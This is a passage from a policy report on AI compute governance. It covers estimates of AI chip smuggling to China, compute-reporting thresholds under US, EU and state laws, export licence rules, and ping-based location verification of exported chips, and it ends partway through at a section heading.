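smuggled total = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through intermediaries

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The ranges are lopsided, so the geometric mean is a reasonable middle, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each. Multiplying these gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes about 82% of smuggled chips go through intermediaries, which raises the total to 143,000.

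In these assumptions, the number of sellers varies fourfold and the volume per seller varies almost sixtyfold. The volume figures are based on what a few traders told reporters, and traders may exaggerate to attract customers. Two brokers who handled the same chips in turn could also both count them. The total could instead be too low, since journalists can't easily detect a company that arranges its own smuggling.

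Sales seem to have risen after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for a seller in those months to the equivalent of 40,000 chips a year. It estimates that resales for 2024 and 2025 together total 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

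Epoch AI combines its diversion-case and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion cases. The median estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure, even though resale has less weight, because both distributions have long upper tails and a very high draw from either can pull up the average.

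Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. Its lower end is above that of either estimate, because the values drawn from the two are seldom both low. This narrowing is reasonable if the estimates' errors are unrelated, but the estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the Supermicro servers mentioned repeatedly in the Financial Times article may be the same ones as in the indictment. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

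### How independent the estimates are

Two earlier estimates gave lower totals. The first is in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by the think tank Center for a New American Security. Its authors, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk then extended the estimate to 2025. The medians and 90% intervals are as follows:

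| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

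These figures agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. ChinaTalk started its projection from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its method for the resale half of its estimate from CNAS, including the number of sellers in 2024 and most of the range for how much each sells. If CNAS misjudged how much the typical seller sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate is the main new evidence, and its median of 530,000 H100e is between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's total.

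The two estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2025, ChinaTalk's figures average 1.44 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's average is higher, at 1.71, because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells. With ChinaTalk's mix, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would equal about 404,000 H100e instead of 480,000. The chip mix explains a little under half of the difference between the estimates for that year.

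Chip counts are easy to confuse with totals in H100-equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This probably refers to Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips rather than ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 H100e.

The trade gap between Malaysia and China is more independent evidence, because it comes from government statistics rather than interviews or indictments. At 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, it would account for between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000. The gap is consistent with that estimate if Malaysia was one of several routes, but it would also be consistent with a total of 300,000. It makes very low estimates less plausible but doesn't help much in choosing among the others.

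### Smuggling's share of China's compute

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. At the top of the estimate's interval, China would have more compute from smuggled chips, measured in H100e, than from chips it bought legally or made itself.

Smuggling may also explain why Epoch AI's two figures for China differ. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips, and adding the estimated 660,000 H100e raises China's share from 5% to between 8% and 9%, much closer to the customs-based figure of about 10%. Customs records can include chips that no seller reported selling to China, as the Malaysian case suggests. But the two datasets also cover different periods, so this comparison doesn't confirm that smuggling explains the difference.

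Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented through remote access together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e to King's lower bound of 670,000 rented H100e gives slightly more than half. An overseer who counted only legal sales and domestic production would therefore miss about half of China's AI compute.

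Smuggling on this scale still doesn't give China as much compute as the largest American companies have. The top of the interval, 1.6 million H100e, is about a ninth of the compute the five hyperscalers owned.

What Chinese developers could do with the smuggled chips depends on how many are in one place. At 40% of peak speed, 660,000 H100e at a single site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 days. The 111,000 H100e missing from Megaspeed's count would need just over two months. A buyer with 2,000 H100s, the largest order that a seller described to the New York Times, would need about ten years. For an overseer concerned with frontier training, following up one discrepancy as large as Megaspeed's is more useful than tracing dozens of small sellers. The small sellers' chips can still run many finished models, however.

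## What companies must report to governments

A government can order a company to report its compute instead of estimating it from cooling towers or customs codes. The United States did this for about fifteen months under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the Commerce Department of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and to report who held the model's parameters and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

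The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a large cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The order didn't specify numerical precision, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. New Carlisle, with 818,000 H100e, would have been well over the threshold at either precision, so its owner would have had to report its computing power, which Epoch AI now has to estimate from outside.

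In September 2024 BIS proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An outside auditor would probably not have seen the reports anyway, because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government keep such information confidential.

### The thresholds in force

The main laws that now use a training-compute threshold are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act:

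| Law | Threshold | Main disclosures | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of the model, technical documentation including compute | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | The public and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

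In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate compute before a large training run begins, so the notice may arrive months before the model is finished. The technical documentation must also include the compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission's AI Office can demand to see it.

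The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this category, but not the compute used to train each one. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. This is the clearest way under any of the three laws for an outsider to see evidence that the developer hasn't published, though the Commission chooses the experts and they must keep what they learn confidential.

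SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that it be amended to bring it closer to SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In both states, whether the duties apply depends on training compute, but developers don't have to report how much they used. A state official who suspected a developer of wrongly placing itself below the threshold would have to open an investigation to find out.

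None of these laws requires companies to report how many chips they have. A 2024 European energy rule comes closer, because it requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report that power and their energy use every year. At Abilene's 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, 500 kilowatts supports about 600 H100e, so the rule covers sites far smaller than those analysts can reliably find in satellite images. But the reports don't distinguish AI chips from other computers, and the public sees only aggregate figures.

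### Two ways to calculate training compute

The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

The other method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

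A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is a good test because its developer published the inputs for both. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. The hardware method gives:

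2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation = 2.0 × 10²⁵ × utilisation

At the 40% utilisation often assumed for large runs, the result is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the second method gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first estimate is 2.4 times the second. They agree only if utilisation was about 16% of the chip's 8-bit peak. That figure is low partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic but longer ones for the rest. Measured against the 16-bit peak, the same run had a utilisation of about 33%. An outsider who assumed 50% of the 8-bit peak would have estimated the model's training compute to be right at the EU threshold, when it was probably a third of that.

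The second method can overestimate compute if it uses a model's total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small part of them for each token. Using the total would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eighteen times the correct figure and well over the EU threshold.

Under the guidelines, an estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer can achieve this because it has logs of its own utilisation, but the number of chips and the dates of the run alone are usually not enough to produce an estimate that accurate.

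### Which computations should count

Both formulas describe one training run, but developers do a lot of other computing to produce a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what belongs in a legal total. The first is to count everything the developer spent on the project. This includes abandoned runs, synthetic data that one model generates to train another, and the stronger "teacher" model that a new model learns to imitate in distillation.

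They were responding partly to the only earlier guidelines they knew of, from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum would count only end-to-end training, leaving out discarded branches and recomputation. Recomputation means deleting intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again later. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step, the operations per parameter rise from six to eight, so leaving out recomputation alone can omit a quarter of the work the chips did.

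Whether a model is covered can depend on which rule is used. The table gives invented amounts for one model, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, and shows which activities the Californian definition and the explanatory text of the EU AI Act mention by name.

| Activity | Amount | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 | named | named | count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | named | fine-tuning named | count |
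| Synthetic data | 1.0 | not named | named | count |
| Training the teacher model | 2.0 | not named | not named | count |
| Discarded runs | 1.5 | not named | not named | count |
| Tests done only for safety | 0.5 | not named | not named | exempt |
| Total counted | | 8.0 | 9.0 | 12.5 |

This model would be below California's threshold of 10²⁶ if only the named activities counted, but above it under the first principle. The EU list only gives examples, so the Commission could count other activities too, but that wouldn't matter here because the model is already far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

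Casper and colleagues' case is strongest for distillation. They point out that DeepSeek reported a cost of less than $6 million for V3 without including its teacher, R1, and conclude that the true cost was much greater. That conclusion now looks doubtful, because DeepSeek later reported that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of its base model. If V3's teacher cost about the same, omitting it understated the total by about 5%. Leaving out the teacher is still a loophole, since another developer's teacher could easily cost more than the student.

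Counting discarded runs could matter more for V3. Its main run used about a third of the EU threshold, so two abandoned runs of the same size would bring the total to about the threshold. But it is hard to decide which work to count, because a laboratory's basic research may help every model it later trains. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay ambiguous.

The second principle exempts open models and data that a developer obtained free from others, partly because the amount of compute that went into them may be unknown. A developer could abuse this exemption by releasing a half-trained model, downloading it again and counting only the compute used to finish training it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might still count the compute behind anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

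The exemption also creates a problem with later fine-tuning. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵, the final model has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, but the second company counts only its own 2 × 10²⁵. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which in this example is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule based on compute will still miss some important modifications, because a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change what a model does.

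Under the third principle, developers may leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data. Otherwise a developer near a threshold would have a reason to do less safety testing. The word "only" is hard to apply, because training that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests may also make it better at following instructions in general. Casper and colleagues' fifth principle would require the developer to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. The fourth allows reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.

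The last two principles concern the thresholds. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties, because a developer can trade one for the other by paying people for data instead of generating it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. At 40% utilisation and the $1.70 per H100e-hour implied by OpenAI's 2025 spending, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $59 million, so a developer could have gone well past the compute threshold without being covered.

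Because costs will keep changing, the seventh principle is to update thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new Act, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but neither process is that fast.

### What export licences record

Export controls produce a different kind of record, about chips rather than training runs. A company that wants to export controlled AI chips applies to BIS for a licence, and must give the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction, according to BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. The Export Administration Regulations, as they stood in August 2026, also required the total "processing performance", or TPP, of the chips in the application. This multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations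 per second, by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP of an H100 ≈ 2,000 × 8 = 16,000

BIS therefore already collects data very close to an H100e count. Dividing the TPP on an application by 16,000 gives the H100e figure for most chips, and adding up the applications for one country would show how much compute applicants had asked BIS to license there.

An export licence permits a shipment but doesn't show how much the company shipped. BIS and the customs authorities get that from the electronic export filing, which states the description, quantity and value of the goods and the licence that covers them. After shipment, BIS can inspect the buyer's premises or demand its books. Unlike the licence and the filing, these end-use checks don't rely on what the exporter declared, but each describes only a single day. The Chip Security Act is aimed at where a chip goes afterwards.

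Chip manufacturers and packagers must also follow procedures added by BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved list. TSMC makes most of these chips, so it knows the customers for most of the world's supply.

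### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B200 does not.

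In return, the exporter has to disclose a good deal. It must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and show that exports to China won't exceed half the American total:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped for US use

Outsiders don't have separate H200 figures because Epoch AI's sales data combine the H200 with the H100. The cap on exports to China, which is half the number of H200s shipped for American use, allows a rough check on Reuters' report of 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. If the exporter shipped them all under this rule, it must have shown the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that at least 1.2 million H200s were shipped for American use.

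The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and protect the site. It must also list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud provider that receives the chips must agree to get permission before transferring the parameters of models trained on them to any undisclosed user. BIS commits to routinely confirming the relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected about 100 more applications a year.

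Before export, the rule requires an independent American laboratory, with no stake in the deal beyond its fee, to test each shipment and certify the chips' speed, memory and connections. The laboratory can test a sample if it, not the exporter, chooses the sample. This testing is a sound check on whether the chips are what the exporter claims. However, the laboratory never sees the data centre, so the statements about remote users and security depend on the buyer's word and any checks BIS makes.

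### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Remote access used to be largely outside these controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changed that although Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act.

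Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has its ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s or 300 B200s.

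The threshold is very low compared with training thresholds. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take just over six months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 26 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. The 15,000 B200s in Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider amount to about 50 times the threshold. Data centres that already provided this much to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule doesn't ban the rentals outright.

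To comply, exporters and data centres must find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. Looking at the parent company is an older idea, which Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) dates to a November 2023 rule on the chips themselves, and BIS (2026) confirmed in May that it still applied. The November rule extends it to tenants and also covers changes after delivery, so a data centre that replaces a Malaysian tenant with a large Chinese one may need a licence even though no chip has moved.

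These duties should produce records, unavailable from public sources, that link data centres to their tenants and tenants to their parent companies. But the duties depend on the provider's "knowledge", and a customer that rents through an apparently unrelated company will try to hide the connection from the provider. A buyer could also use fewer than 750 H100s at each of many unconnected sites, which would be enough to run trained models.

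The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be harder to police. ByteDance, for example, could use the same chips to choose videos for its users and to train a language model. Whether it needs a licence would then depend on what the chips are running, which ownership records can't show.

The rule also requires a licence for any export of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, and BIS has published instructions for these reports. BIS should therefore receive either a licence application or a report for every new legal shipment to the five countries. For Malaysia, these records could eventually give a much better count than customs codes, though they would omit chips already there.

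Parts of the rule may change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The repeal ended another legal use of a training threshold, a control on exporting the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

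### A private overseer at KAUST

In at least one case, the Commerce Department has approved a private company to oversee security at a site with exported chips. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal oversees security for the GPU section of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, according to its own account in *Verifying the Stack* (2026).

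According to this account, the designers based the site's checks directly on the conditions in the BIS export licence. It presents the project as proof that such oversight doesn't slow a deployment. The project met the deadlines of BIS, the manufacturer and the university, and the machine ranked 22nd in the June 2026 Top500. These results are reasonable grounds for thinking that the controls are compatible with a fast computer, but they aren't evidence that the overseer would notice misuse.

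Alvarez & Marsal discloses its role and asks readers to take it into account, because the paper recommends making third-party oversight a regular part of AI exports. The firm also concedes that KAUST had unusual advantages, including individually negotiated licence conditions and years to plan. The site is small by current standards: KAUST planned it with about 2,800 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, or 0.2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A commercial cloud with hundreds of changing tenants would be a much harder test.

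The arrangement shows that BIS is willing to let an outside company check licence conditions. Alvarez & Marsal leaves open how the government should accredit such companies, prevent conflicts of interest and decide who is liable when a check fails. It also raises the concern that a few firms could end up doing all the work.

### Who can see the government's records

Most of what BIS collects stays inside the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, BIS must withhold information from licence applications, required reports and investigations unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. That appears to cover the new reports on shipments to the five countries as well. Access depends on who is asking:

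| Who is asking | Access |
|---|---|
| Agencies that enforce export controls | BIS must share relevant information |
| Other federal agencies | Case by case |
| Committees of Congress | On request from the chair or the senior minority member |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Yes, but it may pass confidential details only to Congress |
| Private auditors, researchers and the public | Only if the Secretary finds release to be in the national interest |

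Researchers have challenged this confidentiality in court. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a non-profit that tracks weapons technology sought licensing records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the D.C. Circuit sided with the Commerce Department. That case concerned an older statute with almost the same wording as the current one. Export filings have separate protection because the Census Bureau administers them under its own confidentiality law (Federal Register, 2025).

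Since August 2025, the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section has required regular reports to Congress on some licence applications. The reports must list the applicant, item, end user, location, value and decision for each application, along with the date, place and result of end-use checks. They cover only buyers that are both located in an arms-embargoed country and on one of two US restriction lists. This excludes Megaspeed, a Singapore company, even though it is now on the Entity List.

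The Secretary could also release total licensed TPP by country and quarter, which would identify few buyers and which outsiders could compare with Epoch AI's estimates and customs data. An auditor examining a particular company could more easily get records from the company itself. The statute restricts what the government releases, so an exporter or data centre can normally show an auditor its own copies of its applications, shipment reports and customer checks. The auditor would still have to trust that these records were complete, because only BIS could confirm it.

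## Checking where exported chips are

An export licence states a chip's destination but can't show where the chip is a year later. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to reach China illegally. Such a device stops being useful once somebody unpacks the chips. A longer-lasting check has to involve the chip itself, and the leading proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

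### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification relies on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores in the chip. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explains that modern GPUs can already prove their identity in this way. A check has four steps:

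1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The conversion uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second, and halves the result because the signal travels both ways:

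maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip delay ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, because the signal would need at least 37.5 milliseconds to get there and back. A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre, and use the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit then rises to 1,500 km, which still rules out Shanghai.

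The check can only narrow a chip's location to an area. The area within 1,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, for example, includes the whole Malay peninsula, Singapore, and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. Delay also depends on more than distance, because cables seldom run in straight lines, network equipment holds signals up, and the chip needs time to sign. These factors make a chip look further away than it is, and a chip across the street could take 10 milliseconds to answer. The server can reduce this error by repeating the ping and keeping the shortest delay, and using several servers narrows the area to the overlap of their circles.

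An approximate location is often enough for export controls, since the main concern is whether a chip is in China. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not there. This is fairly easy with a server in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 1,900 km from the island of Hainan in China's far south. A reply within 18 milliseconds rules out Hainan and everywhere north of it. It is much harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that. This matters because C4ADS traced some smuggled chips through Vietnam. Regulators would have to put servers very close to data centres in such places, or rely on inspectors.

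### What the server can't see

The server times whichever machine holds the chip's key, so the result is only as reliable as the protection of that key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip instead by its hardware fingerprint, the physical characteristics that distinguish it from others of the same model. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but a small test can't reveal an error rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 100 wrong identifications per million chips.

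Tracking exported chips is harder than ordinary asset tracking because the owner may want the tracking to fail, whereas a company tracking its own machines wants it to work. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), stresses that the method must withstand owners with strong reasons to give a false location. A buyer on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case would have the resources to put considerable effort into avoiding detection.

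A missing response is ambiguous too, because a chip can't respond if it is in a box, under repair or switched off, and some data centres deliberately have no connection to outside networks. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong could not have responded to a ping, whether or not their owner was hiding anything.

A missing reply makes it more likely that a chip was smuggled, but doesn't prove it. In a hypothetical example, a regulator expects replies from 100,000 chips, but smugglers have taken 2,000 of them and keep them offline. If 5% of the other 98,000 are off for ordinary reasons, 6,900 chips fail to reply, and 29% of those are smuggled, compared with 2% of all the chips. This helps an investigator a lot, but someone still has to visit the site. Repeating the check over several weeks would help further, because chips under repair usually come back online.

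### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the alternatives in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, somebody other than the owner should be able to confirm the result, the result should be precise enough to be useful, a dishonest owner should find it hard to falsify, and the regulator should be able to run the check again later. Feldgoise described the five categories and the results in an interview with Tavenner:

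| Category | What it involves | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of a company's equipment | No |
| Geolocation | GPS, analysis of the networks a chip connects to, or pings | Only pings |

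All the rejected methods fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, costs less than sending an inspector, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that an owner could stage the scene or generate it with AI. GPS can be much more precise than a ping, but that is little use if the regulator can't trust the reading.

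CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of physical inspections and pings. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, it modelled the cost of both methods and the number of diverted chips that each would be expected to detect, which gives a ratio:

cost-effectiveness = diverted chips detected ÷ dollars spent

Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

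Part of the explanation is probably how the costs grow. If a visit costs $20,000 and a network of servers costs $5 million a year (both figures are invented), a year of the network costs as much as 250 visits, which would cover 250 sites for one day each. The servers could ping every connected chip daily, and adding more chips would cost little. CSET likewise expects the advantage of pings to grow in the long term as companies install more chips.

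The ranking holds across the range of assumptions CSET tried, but the 10 million scenarios all rely on the same model, which could be wrong. A model could easily understate the risk of many failures at once. A flaw in one generation of chips might undermine the check for every chip of that type, whereas a careless inspector affects only a few sites. The ratio also doesn't show how many smuggled chips either method would find in total, or whether the money would be better spent on more investigators.

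CSET is much more reserved about pings than the simulation might suggest. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and concludes that significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention, limit the method's net value. It expects pings to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the higher costs would deter. CSET also recommends keeping physical inspections to follow up the leads, so the choice is how to divide a budget between pings and inspections.

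It is also hard to know where each chip ought to be, because chips often change hands several times on the way to the customer. If each company kept track only of its own buyer, a chip could leave its approved location without anyone being responsible for noticing. CSET therefore wants one body to know each chip's intended location and check that the chip is there, even after a resale. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

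CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran them would be looking for evidence against its own customers. The third party's records could also help an auditor, since a chip that answers within one millisecond from a server in Johor can't be in a data centre 300 km away. The records would make it harder for an owner to show inspectors the same machines at two distant sites, which was one of the difficulties in checking Megaspeed's stock. BIS's rules would determine whether an outside auditor could see them.

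CSET proposes that the government initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, instead of requiring pings, so that industry can develop and test the options. BIS could later require the methods that work best or continue to leave the choice open.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version the same month, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The 2025 Senate version also required exporters to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with their chips.

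On 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but it had a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year takes language from the Act and two other chip bills. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. It describes the provision as new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

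Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, by a critic of the Act, argues that this route inhibits debate. That objection seems fair, whatever one thinks of the proposal, because the bill is more than 4,000 pages long.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a detailed version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

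The definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip), hardware and physical measures, and the Commerce Department decides which is acceptable. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, lists facility inspections, company attestations and pings as the options. These options differ greatly in strength. An attestation is a company's own statement about where its chips are, so alone it would add little to what the company already tells BIS when it applies for a licence. If Commerce accepted only attestations, the Act could be in force for years without producing any independent evidence about location.

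Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two criticisms of the March version. The first is about its reference to "periodic" on-site audits. Owners can prepare for an expected visit, so Rehman wants visits to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The wording allows surprise visits but doesn't require them, and the Commerce Department could require them in its rules.

The other criticism is that the deadlines are too long. If the Act became law at the start of 2027, exporters could ship chips without any mechanism until 2028. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, sellers would deliver roughly 80 million H100e during 2027, four times the world's total stock at the end of 2025. About 23 million of those would go to other countries if the US share stayed at 72%. The one-year deadline is a maximum, so Commerce could act sooner, and Congress could still change the provision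 before the final vote.

Chips already abroad present a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Honest owners could install it on chips they bought years ago, but people holding smuggled chips have no reason to. A check that starts in 2028 is also unlikely to find the hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

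### Whether the checks are feasible

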